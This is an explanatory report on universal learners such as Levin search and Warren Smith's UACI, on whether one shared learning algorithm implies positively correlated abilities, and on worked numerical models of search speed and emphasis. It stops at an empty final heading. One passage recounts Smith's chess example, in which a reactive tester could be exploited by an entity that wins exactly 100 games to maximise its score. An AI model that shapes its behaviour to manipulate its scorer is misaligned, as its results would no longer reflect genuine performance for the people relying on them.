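# Universal learning algorithms and the correlations between task abilities

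## What a universal learner is, and what correlations between abilities measure

A universal learner is an algorithm that, given enough time, does about as well on any task in a very wide class as any specialised algorithm. In 1973, the mathematician Leonid Levin published the best-known building block for such algorithms, now called Levin search. Universal learners raise the question of whether, if people or machines all share one learning algorithm, those that are good at one task will also be good at the others.

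If people use one procedure for algebra, crosswords and navigation, those who run it faster should be better at all three, so these abilities should rise and fall together across people. In *Mathematical definition of "intelligence" (and consequences)* (2006), Warren D. Smith reached that expectation after designing a universal learner of his own. He also described the rival intuition that someone might be good at algebra because more of their brain is devoted to it, which leaves less for crosswords. In that case, the abilities would trade off.

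### Correlation belongs to a population

Suppose three people take an algebra test and a crossword test. Ann scores 10 on both. Ben scores 20 in algebra and 30 in crosswords, and Cara scores 30 and 20. The average on each test is 20. The covariance of the two tests is the average, over the three people, of each person's difference from the algebra average times their difference from the crossword average. The products are (−10) × (−10) = 100 for Ann, 0 × 10 = 0 for Ben and 10 × 0 = 0 for Cara, so the covariance is 100/3, or about 33.3.

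That number depends on the units of the scores. Dividing it by the standard deviations of the two tests (the usual measure of spread, about 8.16 for each test here) removes the units and gives the correlation, which always lies between −1 and 1. For Ann, Ben and Cara it is 0.5. A positive correlation means that people above average on one test tend to be above average on the other, but not always that whoever does better on one does better on both. Ben beats Cara at crosswords but loses to her at algebra. The English psychologist Charles Spearman found a similar exception in a school where musical talent correlated positively with every subject he examined. In a footnote to *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), he noted that the best musician there was far from the top intellectually.

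Ann alone has a score in algebra and a score in crosswords, but no correlation between them. The same is true of a single algorithm. If three identical copies of a program run on identical hardware, they all get the same marks, so every distance from the average is zero and the correlation formula gives zero divided by zero. For a correlation to exist, the copies must differ in some way, such as in their speed or in the kinds of solution they spend time on. The encyclopedia article *g factor (psychometrics)* explains that in human testing the general factor, defined below, is a source of differences among individuals, so it makes no sense to describe one person's abilities as consisting of it. Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that an IQ, too, by definition places a person relative to some larger group, so they look for an absolute measure for machines.

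The sign of a correlation can depend on which individuals are included and how they differ. In one of Spearman's smaller experiments, sharpness of the senses and intelligence had a correlation of −0.39 after he corrected for measurement error. Age was affecting the two measures in opposite directions, and when he corrected for that too, the correlation became +0.41. The sample was too small for him to rely much on either figure, and he included the case mainly as a warning about irrelevant differences such as age.

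### The positive manifold and the general factor

Researchers collect the correlations between more than two tests in a square table called a correlation matrix. It has one row and one column for each test, and 1s down the diagonal because every test correlates perfectly with itself. When all the pairwise correlations are positive, this is called a positive manifold. Spearman found one in 1904 among 24 village schoolchildren. He compared their ability to tell apart pitches, shades of light and weights with three people's gradings of their intelligence. All nine correlations were positive, the smallest 0.25 and the average 0.38. From these and similar results he concluded that all branches of intellectual activity share one fundamental function, or group of functions.

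The general factor, or g, condenses such a table into a single score. It is the weighted sum of task scores that accounts for the most variance (the square of the standard deviation), provided that all the weights have the same sign. For example, suppose there are two tasks whose scores have correlation r and have each been rescaled to have average 0 and variance 1. The sum of the two scores divided by √2 measures how well a person does overall, and their difference divided by √2 measures how much better the person does on one task than the other. These two new scores are uncorrelated. The first has variance (1 + 1 + 2r)/2 = 1 + r, and the second has variance 1 − r.

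Those two variances are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which are the amounts of variance along its independent directions. They always add up to the number of tasks. With r = 0.5, as for Ann, Ben and Cara, they are 1.5 and 0.5, so the overall direction accounts for 1.5 out of 2, or 75% of the variance. With r = 0, both equal 1, so neither direction accounts for more variance than the other. With r = −0.5, the larger eigenvalue belongs to the difference score, whose weights have opposite signs. In that population, there is no general factor, and the best single summary of a person is which task they favour.

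The percentage depends on how many tasks there are. If N tasks all correlate with one another at r, the largest eigenvalue is 1 + (N − 1)r. At r = 0.5, the percentage is 75% for two tasks (1.5 out of 2) and 55% for ten (5.5 out of 10), even though the correlation between each pair is the same.

A positive manifold guarantees a general factor. Smith cites the Perron–Frobenius theorem, which says that a square table whose entries are all positive has exactly one direction with all-positive weights, and that this direction belongs to the largest eigenvalue. But a population can have a general factor without a positive manifold. For example, if one task correlates at 0.5 with each of two others, and those two correlate with each other at −0.1, the eigenvalues are about 1.66, 1.10 and 0.24. The weights on the leading direction are all positive, and it accounts for 55% of the variance, despite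 the negative correlation. Floyd (2009) notes a milder case in real test data, where the first component can have all-positive weights even though some tests are barely correlated. Finding out whether abilities trade off therefore requires looking at the individual pairs.

Neither the positive manifold nor the factor shows what causes the correlations. Spearman illustrated a shared cause with two men whose fortunes correlate because both hold shares in the same stock, but he allowed that a more complicated interaction of forces could also produce a correlation. Psychologists often attribute the manifold to one dominant hidden variable tied to a single process or capacity, but *A dynamical model of general intelligence* (2006) derives the same pattern from mental processes that help one another develop.

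### How Levin search works

Levin search is for problems whose answers are quick to check, however hard they are to find. In three-colouring, for example, the task is to paint each point in a network one of three colours so that no two linked points match. Checking a proposed colouring only requires going through the list of links, but finding a valid one can take far longer. Levin (2022), in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, recalls that his teacher Andrei Kolmogorov thought the method's optimality too abstract for the issue at hand, but agreed to let Levin include it in the 1973 paper.

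*Algorithmic Information Theory* (Hutter, 2007) introduces the method with an example of two programs. Either might solve the problem, and nobody knows which is faster. The method runs them side by side, each at half speed, and stops as soon as one finds the answer. This takes at most twice as long as running the faster program alone.

Levin search extends this to all programs. There are infinitely many, so they cannot have equal shares of the time. Each program's share depends on its code length, the number of bits needed to write it in a given language. A program of length l gets a fraction 2^−l of the time, so every extra bit halves its share. In a toy language with only four programs, written 0, 10, 110 and 111, the shares would be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to 1. None of these codes is the beginning of another, and in any language with that property the shares never add up to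 more than 1, however many programs it contains.

Most of the programs are useless. Some never stop, and some, in Hutter's example, just print "Hello World". The search therefore checks every output and halts at the first one that passes.

The bound on solving time follows from the shares. A program of length l advances one step for every 2^l steps of the whole search. If it needs t steps to produce an answer and have it checked, the search will finish within

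2^l × t steps,

and sooner if some other program gets there first. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, states the bound in this form. For a 10-bit program that needs 1,000 steps, checking included, the search takes at most about 1,024 × 1,000 = 1,024,000 steps.

The program that sets the bound need not be the fastest one. A 20-bit program that solved the same problem in only 100 steps would give a limit of about 105 million, roughly a hundred times that of the 10-bit program. An 11-bit program would give the same limit as the 10-bit one if it needed 500 steps. Each extra bit of length doubles the limit, and halving the running time offsets it. Levin's measure of how hard an answer is to find includes this tradeoff by adding the program's length to the logarithm of its running time.

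*Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) describes the usual version of the search, which runs in phases so that a computer never has to run infinitely many programs at once. In phase i, the search runs every program of length up to i, one after another, for at most 2^(i−l) steps each, including checks, where l is the program's length. The 512 steps that the 10-bit program gets in phase 19 are too few, but the 1,024 it gets in phase 20 are enough. With codes like those of the toy language, all twenty phases together take at most about 2.1 million steps, so starting over in each phase roughly doubles the number of steps.

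### What "universal" promises

The factor 2^l depends on the program and the language, not on the size of the problem. If a 10-bit program solves three-colouring, Levin search is at most 1,024 times slower than that program, whether the network has ten points or ten million. The bound holds even if no one knows in advance that the program exists. A universal learner does "about as well" as a specialist in the sense that it is slower by at most a constant factor.

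The constant factor in this guarantee can be enormous. For a 100-bit program, which is still very short by ordinary standards, it is about 10^30. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, restate the bound for current AI systems and call the factor potentially "astronomically large". Hutter's 2007 guide judges the plain method unusable for the same reason. Hutter's 2002 paper gives another algorithm, which also covers problems whose solutions can't be checked quickly. It runs at most 5 times slower than any program whose correctness and speed it can prove, apart from some additional running time. That additional time includes a fixed delay, which is added to the running time instead of multiplying it. The delay grows exponentially with the length of the proof, and Hutter admits that his estimates of it are "tremendous".

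Achille and Soatto credit Ray Solomonoff, another founder of the field, with observing that experience can shrink the constant. A solver that has met related problems can reuse parts of old solutions, and so write the next successful program in fewer bits. Cutting a program from 20 bits to 10 makes the constant 1,024 times smaller. This reuse turns a search procedure into something that learns. Levin doubts that the constant has to be huge. He argues that human brains evolved for jumping in trees and yet prove Fermat's theorem, so they must contain a guessing method that is both quite universal and quite efficient, though he calls this a feeling. The formal question of whether every algorithm for a problem like three-colouring can be made ten times faster on infinitely many networks is still open in his account.

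The guarantee compares one searcher with the best program for a task, but the constants matter a good deal when a correlation compares searchers with each other. Suppose two universal machines run Levin search at the same speed but in different languages, and the best program for some task takes 10 bits in the first machine's language and 15 in the second's. The limit on solving time is then 32 times higher for the second machine.

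## Warren Smith's universal learner and his prediction about human abilities

Levin search stops at the first answer that passes a check. Much of what people learn has no such stopping point, because one answer can be better than another and there is always a next problem. Smith, a mathematician, designed his universal learner for endless series of problems with graded answers. He first defined the tests it would have to do well on.

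### An intelligence test as a pair of programs

Smith defines a test as two programs, a problem generator and a solution checker. The generator uses random bits to produce an endless series of problems, each with secret data that may help with scoring. The checker reads a problem, its secret data and a proposed answer, and returns a score, a whole number no lower than zero. Smith calls the test-taker the entity under test. It sees each problem but not the secret data or the generator's code. It may submit any number of trial answers and learn their scores, but only its last answer before it asks for the next problem counts. Its result is its total score by a given time.

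In one of Smith's examples, the generator scrambles a Rubik's cube with D random moves. An answer that restores the cube in M moves scores 12D/(1 + M), rounded up, and any other answer scores 0. For a cube scrambled with 10 moves, a 9-move solution scores 12 and a 19-move solution scores 6. The entity receives the cube as a string of bits without instructions, so it has to work out from the scores what the string represents and what a good answer looks like. Smith considers this an advantage because the test doesn't depend on any human language.

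Both programs must run in polynomial time, meaning that their number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. This keeps the marking quick, so anyone who doubts a score can check it. The problems can still be hard to solve, as with three-colouring. Computer scientists call the class of problems with quickly checkable answers NP. Smith argues that this class is wide enough, because a machine that could solve any NP problem could find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open conjecture, if there is one of 500 pages or fewer. He leaves out tasks such as composing a good tune, because only people can judge the result.

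There are infinitely many tests of this form, and one entity can beat another on some and lose on others. Smith calls an entity "more intelligent" than another without qualification only if, in the long run, it does at least as well on every test and better on some. His main theorem is that a single learner can, at least in the limit, do as well as any competitor on every test, even though intelligence defined this way seems to have as many dimensions as there are tests.

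### How the UACI works

Smith calls this learner a uniformly asymptotically competitive intelligence, or UACI. In the long run, its expected total score on any test is at least as high as that of any polynomial-time competitor, and it uses at most a constant factor more computing time. He proves that a UACI is possible by describing one.

The learner works through a list of all polynomial-time programs. Smith puts a counter at the front of each program to make sure that it stops in polynomial time. The program measures its input, sets the counter to some polynomial in the input's length, subtracts one at every step and halts at zero. With each new problem, the learner considers another program and estimates what it would have scored on the problems so far. If that is more than the program currently in use would have scored, the learner switches to the new one.

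Suppose a test gives one point for returning the bits of the problem in reverse order. A program that always answers 0 will score almost nothing. A program that copies the problem earns a point whenever the string reads the same both ways, so the learner will switch to copying when it reaches that program. Eventually it reaches a program that reverses the string. This program would have scored on every problem so far, so the learner switches to it and never switches again.

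Programs may use random bits, so a single trial can be misleading. The learner reruns its candidates with fresh random bits and averages the results. The learner has no way to confirm that it has found the best program, so the search must go on forever. Smith splits the computing time equally between the search and the best program so far, so the learner takes about twice as long as the competitor it has copied. He also gives a schedule on which the search's share shrinks and the slowdown factor approaches 1, but the search keeps its full half until about the 4 × 10^20th problem.

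The proof is sketchy in places. For instance, the definition of a test lets the entity have trial answers marked only for the current problem, but the estimates seem to require marking new answers to old problems. Trying all the candidates on each problem before moving on might be enough to fix this.

A more serious practical limitation of the theorem is that the time needed to find a competitor with a code length of ℓ bits grows as 2^ℓ, because there are about 2^ℓ programs of that length. In Levin search, a factor of this size multiplies the solving time for every new problem, but for the UACI it is mainly a delay before the learner catches up.

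Smith uses cryptography to argue that no learner can avoid this delay in general. A cipher such as AES, a widely used encryption standard, scrambles messages with a secret key. If a test gives points for scrambling messages correctly, a short program can get full marks, since it only has to contain the cipher and the key. But finding that program from examples means finding the key, and cryptographers generally believe that for a good cipher with an N-bit key this takes about 2^N steps, or about 3.4 × 10^38 for a 128-bit key. If they are right, no method can reliably find the best program of a given length much faster than by trying every program of that length.

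This argument depends on an unproved conjecture and concerns the worst case. A learner could still be quick on the tasks that come up in practice, and it would have to be to resemble a person. Smith estimates that the plain version, which just goes through the list, would need at least 10^999 computer-years to overtake people at essentially everything.

### The hypothesis about people

Smith conjectures that human intelligence is built in essentially the same way as the UACI. He calls this the Human UACI Hypothesis and admits that it is deliberately vague. Jürgen Schmidhuber had earlier speculated that human intelligence might be a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will bring more reward. Smith rejects that idea because people have no model of their surroundings precise enough for such proofs. The UACI doesn't need them because it evaluates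 programs by their scores.

He supports the hypothesis with four bodies of evidence: the positive correlations between mental tests, the order in which children's abilities develop, forgetting, and the time people take to learn things and solve problems. He finds each piece weak by itself but counts at least 12 points on which the evidence agrees with the hypothesis. He reasons that if each had a probability of 1/2 of going against the hypothesis, the chance that all 12 would agree is 1 in 4,096, which justifies a confidence of about 99.9%.

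That calculation is hard to accept because it treats the 12 points as independent and assumes that a false hypothesis would have failed on half of them. A deliberately vague hypothesis is unlikely to fail that often. The correlations had also been known for about a century when Smith wrote, so he was explaining them rather than predicting them.

The evidence from children also leads Smith to change the hypothesis. Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist whose observations he relies on, found that children begin with crude methods and refine them. Four-year-olds think a row of checkers contains more checkers after someone spreads it out. They are using length to measure quantity, which works much of the time, and they later replace it with a better method. Smith infers that the human search starts from rough outlines, refines those that succeed, and prefers simpler programs, rather than going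 through programs in alphabetical order. He also proposes an inborn scheduler that permits some kinds of learning only at certain ages, along with inborn rewards for exploring.

These additions make the hypothesis more believable as a description of people. They also introduce many more ways people could differ, which matters for the correlations.

### From one algorithm to positive correlations

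Smith's argument for positive correlations is only a few sentences long and comes at the end of a long section on mental testing. He hypothesizes that the human mind works roughly like a UACI. If so, every task depends on the same search for a program that does it well, so people whose search performs better should tend to do better at everything, and all the correlations should be positive. Smith identifies the general factor with the overall performance of the UACI, and he notes that if the correlations are all high enough, one factor must dominate.

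Smith leaves the step about differences between people mostly implicit. He goes almost directly from "one universal algorithm" to positive correlations, but if all learners were identical, there would be no correlations between their task abilities. The argument therefore depends on how people differ. If they differ only in overall search power, meaning whatever makes a person's search faster or better on every task, the conclusion follows.

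In a paragraph marked "Warning", Smith noted another way people might differ. The search inside the UACI might have an adjustable parameter, and turning it up could put more emphasis on some parts of the search over programs and less on others. People could then differ in search emphasis, which is how an individual divides a fixed effort among regions of the space of programs. Someone with a high setting would find some kinds of program sooner and others later, so skills that depend on the former could correlate negatively with skills that depend on the latter. This is the same kind of trade-off as the one between algebra and crosswords, but it occurs within a single universal algorithm.

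To keep his prediction, Smith has to assume that the general factor far outweighs any such parameters. He suggests that they might be rare, unimportant or undetectable, or might not exist because the algorithm is fixed. They might also operate at such a low level, with so much complexity between them and any high-level skill, that they don't clearly favour one skill over another.

A fixed algorithm would be the simplest solution, but it fits poorly with Smith's account of childhood, in which people have inborn schedules and rewards that could easily vary. The suggestion about low-level parameters is more plausible. For example, the amount of fast memory in a computer's processor affects both spreadsheets and games, although nobody chose it with either in mind. But some programs gain much more from extra memory than others, so a low-level difference need not affect all tasks equally.

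If the parameters were merely undetectable, people's abilities would still trade off, but the tests would not show it. That could happen if every test drew on many regions of the search at once. This would save the prediction about test scores, but not the idea that people who are better at one thing are generally better at another. For the parameters to be unimportant, differences in search emphasis would have to be small compared with differences in overall search power, and Smith estimates neither.

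In his summary of the section, Smith writes that the prediction "seems obvious" but that this is "merely a heuristic commonsense feeling" without rigorous proof.

It is also unclear which correlations would count against the hypothesis. Smith takes positive correlations as confirmation. For the few negative ones he knows of, he suggests that one of the two abilities is inborn and doesn't rely on the general algorithm, as may be true of telling left hands from right hands in pictures. The Warning would provide another explanation. Smith recommends studying how such exceptional abilities develop in infants, which could help distinguish the explanations. If an ability is present before a child has had much chance to learn it, a difference in search emphasis is unlikely to be the cause.

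### What the theorems imply about differences between learners

The UACI theorem gives little support to the prediction. Smith (2006), in *Mathematical definition of “intelligence” (abbreviated version)*, also states a two-way simulation theorem, under which any two UACIs can and will simulate each other. Each is slower than the other by at most a factor that can be arbitrarily close to 1, plus a fixed delay that may be very large. Smith presents this as an immediate consequence of the UACI theorem, since each UACI is a program that the other must eventually match.

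If everyone is a UACI, the relative differences between people's abilities shrink towards zero on every task in the long run, so any correlation between abilities has to come from the delays. The theorem guarantees that the delays are finite, but we can't infer from it whether someone with a short delay on one task will also have a short delay on another.

For example, suppose learners A and B run on identical computers and take two tests. Each test gives no points until the learner finds the right program, and one point per second from then on. A needs 1,000 seconds to find the program for the first test and 9,000 seconds for the second, while B needs 9,000 and 1,000. After 10,000 seconds, A has 9,000 points on the first test and 1,000 on the second, and B has the reverse. The correlation between scores on the two tests is −1 in this population of two. After 10 million seconds, both learners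 have more than 9.99 million points on each test, and their scores differ by less than 0.1%, in keeping with the theorem. But the correlation is still −1, because it doesn't depend on how large the differences are. If A had needed 1,000 seconds on both tests and B 9,000 on both, the correlation would have been +1, which is also compatible with everything Smith proved.

Differences in performance caused by hardware can last, since the theorem compares learners on the same hardware. If A's computer were twice as fast as B's, A could keep earning points at about twice the rate on any test where the rate depends on computing speed. This would produce positive correlations that never fade. But a collection of separate, specialised programs would also benefit from a faster computer, so a positive correlation that comes from speed is no evidence that a single universal algorithm performs all the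 tasks.

The long run also matters little for people. An 80-year life lasts about 2.5 billion seconds, far less than the 10^999 years Smith estimates for the plain UACI. A better search would take less time, but people would still take their tests well before it had reached every possible competitor. Their scores depend on what the search tries early on, which is where differences in emphasis would show.

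Another of Smith's theorems shows that a learner can do well on one test and fail another completely. For any test U of the kind he defines, Smith constructs a second test, B, whose problems have an easily recognised form that U almost never produces. He then modifies a UACI so that whenever a problem has that form, it gives an answer that scores zero on B. The modified learner always scores zero on B but still does as well as any competitor on U in the long run.

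Now suppose half of a population is modified learners on fast computers, which score 100 on U and 0 on B. The other half is ordinary UACIs on slow computers, which score 80 on both. Everyone above average on U is below average on B, so the correlation is −1. The example is artificial, and the modified learners are no longer UACIs, because they fail on B. But it shows that excellent performance on one test, however broad, doesn't guarantee any competence on another. Smith's prediction requires that people have intact universal learners and differ mainly in overall search power.

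### Solomonoff, Hutter, Legg and the replies to Smith

Smith wrote most of his paper before he learned of similar earlier work. Solomonoff had worked on universal learning since the 1960s. In the version closest to Smith's, a learner sees a series of questions with their answers and has to predict the answer to the next question. Smith objects that real problems often have no single correct answer, and that a learner may receive only a score. In Hutter's more general framework, AIXI, an agent acts in an environment that can react to what it does. Smith describes his own work as largely a rediscovery of Hutter's and roughly a special case of it, with quick programs and an environment that doesn't react. He says the comparison with psychological evidence was new, so the hypothesis about people and the argument about correlations are his own contribution.

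Smith uses an example from chess to defend the restriction to environments that don't react. A reactive tester could give high scores for beating it at chess, but never again award anything to an entity that wins more than 100 games. The best strategy would then be to win exactly 100 games. Smith would rather have a machine that gives the best answer it can to each problem, without trying to influence the tester.

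Smith's theorem about tests U and B came out of a disagreement with Legg and Hutter, who had proposed a single measure of intelligence in place of his infinitely many tests. Their measure is the sum of an agent's expected rewards in all computable environments, with each environment weighted by 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Simple environments therefore count most. Smith's theorem rules out a universal test of the kind he defined, but he conjectured that a test that adapts to the entity's weaknesses might be universal.

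He also had more direct objections to their measure. It puts nearly all the weight on a limited number of simple environments, so an unintelligent agent with a ready-made response for each could score close to the maximum. The weights also depend on the programming language used to describe the environments. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits to any description, and they expect this number to be small for reasonable languages. But each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so if one environment's description becomes 15 bits longer and another's stays the same, their relative weight changes by a factor of 32,768. Hibbard (2008) later supported Smith's concern by showing that the measure is biased unless one restricts the choice of universal machine, which corresponds to the programming language here.

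Legg and Hutter (2007) replied to Smith's definition of intelligence in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*. They see no reason for the definition to include a practical restriction to problems "in P", the class that computers can solve in polynomial time. They argue that an agent that could sometimes solve NP problems as well would surely be more intelligent. This objection is partly mistaken, because Smith requires only that answers can be marked quickly, and his tests include NP problems. But it does apply to the problems Smith deliberately excludes, whose answers nobody can check quickly, such as finding the best move in a large game.

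Legg and Hutter also complain that Smith never specifies the tests and instead invites researchers to contribute them to a common pool. That is correct, but Smith considers it unavoidable because he thinks no single test is enough. He imagined a pool of about 20,000 tests and an annual contest open to people and machines. Finally, Legg and Hutter object that his tests are passive, while success in the real world requires choosing actions that affect what happens next.

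None of these criticisms concerns the correlations. Smith had hoped for a wider response and drafted a short consensus statement for prominent researchers to sign, but by 22 May 2006 only he had signed it. The statement covered the definition, the existence of a universal but impractical learner, and the contest, but not the hypothesis about people.

Preetum Nakkiran's *Turing-Universal Learners with Optimal Scaling Laws* (2021) gives a related result. It extends Levin search to a learner that improves with more data at the best rate any learning algorithm can achieve within a given running time, while taking only slightly longer itself. Like Smith's guarantee, this one holds in the limit, and it doesn't establish how two such learners would compare after a modest amount of training.

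Hibbard also proved a "No Free Lunch" result for a finite version of Legg and Hutter's measure. In results of this kind, all agents do equally well on average when every possible task counts equally. If every agent has the same total score over N tasks, the total has no variance, so the covariances between tasks must cancel the tasks' variances. When all the tasks have equal variance, the average correlation between them is −1/(N − 1), or −0.5 for three tasks. Whatever algorithm the agents use, a positive manifold is then impossible over the full set of tasks and can appear only within a subset.

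## A population of program searchers, worked through with numbers

Smith expected every correlation between abilities to be positive, provided that differences in overall search power far outweigh differences in search emphasis. He didn't say how large the gap has to be, but it can be calculated for a small model. The model is original to this report, and its numbers don't describe real people.

### Speed, shares and solving time

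Each member of the population is a searcher that works at speed S, in steps per second. Each task has its solution in its own region of the space of programs, and the searcher gives a share w_i of its time to the region for task i. The shares add up to 1. If the solution takes c_i steps of work within its region, the solving time is

T_i = c_i / (S × w_i).

Suppose an algebra problem takes 300 steps. A searcher that makes one step per second and spends a quarter of its time on the algebra region needs 300 ÷ 1/4 = 1,200 seconds. If it spends three quarters of its time there, it needs 400 seconds. Doubling its speed would halve both times.

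Ability on task i is minus the natural logarithm of the solving time:

ability_i = ln S + ln w_i − ln c_i.

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so doubling the speed adds the same amount (ln 2, about 0.69) to every ability, however hard the task. The term ln c_i is the same for everyone, so it doesn't affect the correlations.

The model measures time because accuracy would not distinguish these searchers. As long as no share is zero, every searcher eventually solves every task, so without a time limit they would all get full marks. Achille and Soatto likewise observe that for AI systems that can check their own answers, learning shortens the search but does not improve final accuracy.

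Speed and shares vary independently in the model, so a searcher's speed gives no clue to how it divides its time.

### When only speed varies

If all searchers divide their time in the same way, their abilities differ only because of ln S. A searcher twice as fast as another is 0.69 ahead on every task, even one that gets only 1% of each searcher's time, so all the correlations between task abilities are 1.

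Real tests also involve luck. If luck adds an independent variance of 0.25 to each ability, and ln S also has a variance of 0.25, the correlation falls to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5. More luck would bring the correlation closer to zero, but not below it. A modest positive correlation can therefore occur in a population where everyone has the same emphasis.

The correlations can stay positive without logarithmic scoring. One test might count the problems solved in an hour, and another might pass everyone who finishes within ten minutes. The scores would no longer be perfectly correlated, but a faster searcher would never do worse than a slower one on either test. By Chebyshev's association inequality, if two scores depend only on the same quantity, and neither falls when that quantity rises, their covariance can't be negative.

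Jakubowski (2020), in *A complement to the Chebyshev integral inequality*, gives a two-line proof. We pick two members of the population at random, allowing the same one to come up twice, and multiply the difference between their scores on the first test by the difference on the second. The covariance is half the average of this product. For Ann, Ben and Cara, whose algebra and crossword scores were 10 and 10, 20 and 30, and 30 and 20, the product is 200 for Ann and Ben, 200 for Ann and Cara, and −100 for Ben and Cara. Half the average over all nine possible draws is 33.3, the covariance found before. When only speed varies, the faster of any two searchers does at least as well on both tests, so no pair has a negative product, as Ben and Cara do, and the covariance can't be negative. Jakubowski also proves that the covariance is then zero only if one of the tests gives everyone the same score,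 as a very easy test might.

### When several things vary

Searchers could also differ in other ways, such as memory and patience. Harris's inequality extends Chebyshev's to any number of independent parameters, provided each one moves both scores in the same direction. *Concentration of multi-overlaps for random ferromagnetic spin models* (2019) proves the extension by adding one parameter at a time.

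When searchers differ in both speed and memory, the covariance between their scores on the two tasks is the average covariance within groups of equal speed plus the covariance between group averages. Within each group, only memory varies, so Chebyshev's inequality rules out a negative covariance. Faster groups have averages at least as high on both tasks, so the covariance between group averages can't be negative either, and neither can the overall covariance.

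So no covariance is negative if no parameter helps one task while hurting another. Smith's short argument needed this condition, and the adjustable search parameter in his Warning violates it.

The condition rules out negative correlations but doesn't guarantee positive ones. The simplest version of the inequality, which *Quantitative Correlation Inequalities via Semigroup Interpolation* (2020) calls the Harris–Kleitman theorem, covers traits that each person has with probability 1/2 and tasks that each person either passes or fails. Suppose half the population has skill A, half has B and half has C, all independently. If one task requires A and B, and another requires B and C, a quarter of the population passes each and an eighth passes both, which gives a correlation of 1/3. This correlation comes from the shared skill B, without any universal algorithm. If the second task requires only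 C, the correlation is 0.

The parameters also have to be independent. Suppose people buy computers on similar budgets, so those who choose a fast processor tend to settle for less memory. Let speed and memory each have variance 1. One test score is twice the speed plus the memory, and another is the speed plus twice the memory. The correlation between the scores is 0.8 if speed and memory are uncorrelated, but about −0.36 if speed and memory have a correlation of −0.9, even though both components help on both tests.

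### Two speeds and two ways to divide time

Now let emphasis vary as well. There are two tasks, algebra and crosswords, and each takes 300 steps. Half the searchers give algebra 3/4 of their time and crosswords 1/4, and the other half do the reverse. Half of each group runs at speed 1 and half at speed k, so there are four equally common types. With k = 2, their solving times are:

| Searcher | Algebra | Crosswords |
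|---|---|---|
| Slow, favours algebra | 400 s | 1,200 s |
| Slow, favours crosswords | 1,200 s | 400 s |
| Fast, favours algebra | 200 s | 600 s |
| Fast, favours crosswords | 600 s | 200 s |

On the logarithmic scale, speed puts a searcher half of ln 2, or about 0.35, above or below the average ability on both tasks. Emphasis puts it half of ln 3, or about 0.55, above the average on one task and the same distance below on the other. The fast searcher that favours algebra is therefore 0.35 + 0.55 = 0.90 above average in algebra and 0.55 − 0.35 = 0.20 below average in crosswords. The product of these two differences is −0.18. The slow searcher that favours algebra is 0.20 above average in algebra and 0.90 below in crosswords, which also gives −0.18. The other two types give the same product, so the covariance, which is the average of the products, is −0.18.

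The variance of each ability is the average of 0.90² and 0.20², or about 0.42, so the correlation is −0.18/0.42 = −0.43. For any speed ratio k and share ratio r, the same steps lead to

correlation = ((ln k)² − (ln r)²) / ((ln k)² + (ln r)²).

With r = 3, as here, the correlation is −0.43 at k = 2, 0 at k = 3 and +0.23 at k = 4. In general, it is positive exactly when the speed ratio k exceeds the share ratio r. This is because a slow searcher that favours algebra solves the algebra task sooner than a fast one that neglects it when k is below 3, but both fast types solve both tasks sooner than either slow type when k is above 3.

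A milder emphasis is easier to outweigh. If the shares are 0.4 and 0.6, the share ratio is only 1.5, and doubling the speed gives a correlation of +0.49. If they are 0.1 and 0.9, speeds have to differ by more than a factor of nine to outweigh the emphasis.

The value of k at which the correlation changes sign depends on the scale. At k = 3, where the logarithmic abilities are uncorrelated, the raw solving times have a correlation of −0.11, and so do the numbers of problems solved per hour. On both of those scales, the correlation turns positive only when k passes about 3.7. Two researchers who tested the same population could therefore disagree about the sign because one of them took logarithms. This can't happen when only speed varies, since Chebyshev's inequality holds on any scale that preserves the order of the scores.

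### What happens with more regions

With two regions, any extra time for one comes entirely from the other, but with more regions the loss is spread among the others. Suppose there are n tasks, each with its own region, and every possible division of time is equally likely. We can produce such a division by breaking a stick at n − 1 random points and using the lengths of the pieces as the shares. The shares then follow a Dirichlet distribution with all parameters equal to 1.

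The correlation now depends on three quantities. The first is V, the variance of ln S. The second is U, the variance of the logarithm of a share, which for this distribution is

U = 1 + 1/2² + ... + 1/(n − 1)².

The third is C, the strength of the competition. The covariance between the logarithms of two shares is −C, where

C = 1/n² + 1/(n + 1)² + ...,

a sum that goes on forever. Since speed adds V to every variance and every covariance, the correlation between any two abilities is (V − C)/(V + U).

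With two regions, U is 1 and C is about 0.645. If V is 0.25, the correlation is (0.25 − 0.645)/1.25 = −0.32. With ten regions and the same V, U is about 1.540 and C is about 0.105, so the correlation is 0.145/1.790 = +0.08. A searcher one standard deviation above the average in ln S is about 1.65 times as fast as a typical one if the variance is 0.25, and about 2.7 times as fast if the variance is 1.

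| Number of regions | Correlation if V = 0.25 | Correlation if V = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.32 | +0.18 |
| 3 | −0.10 | +0.27 |
| 5 | +0.02 | +0.32 |
| 10 | +0.08 | +0.35 |
| 100 | +0.13 | +0.38 |

Competition between regions weakens as their number grows, because the extra time given to one is taken in smaller amounts from each of the others. Suppose a searcher divides its time equally and then raises one region's share by a fifth. With two regions, the shares become 60% and 40%, so tasks in the other region take 25% longer. With ten regions, the favoured share rises from 10% to 12% and each of the others falls to about 9.8%, so their tasks take only 2.3% longer. The contribution of speed doesn't shrink as regions are added. The correlations are positive when V is greater than C, and C is roughly 1/n, where n is the number of regions. With V at 0.25, they change from negative to positive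 between four regions and five.

The correlations level off below 1, at 0.13 for V = 0.25 and 0.38 for V = 1. With very many regions, a large share for one task takes almost nothing from any other single task, but the shares still vary a lot. This variation acts like luck that affects each task separately.

These ceilings come from assuming that all divisions of time are equally likely, including very lopsided ones. With ten regions, the standard deviation of a share is then about 9 percentage points around an average of 10%. If searchers divide their time more evenly, so that the standard deviation is about 3 points (a Dirichlet distribution with all parameters equal to 10), the correlation for V = 0.25 rises from 0.08 to 0.70.

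Adding tests doesn't have the same effect as adding regions. Suppose ten tests draw on two regions, five on each, with V at 0.25. Tests in the same region have a correlation of 1, and tests in different regions still have a correlation of −0.32. Adding another hundred tests wouldn't change either correlation. Smith hoped that adjustable parameters might operate at too low a level to favour particular skills. In the model, his hope holds if the parameters shift time among many small regions, but not if they shift it between a few large ones.

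### The general direction and the lower limit on correlations

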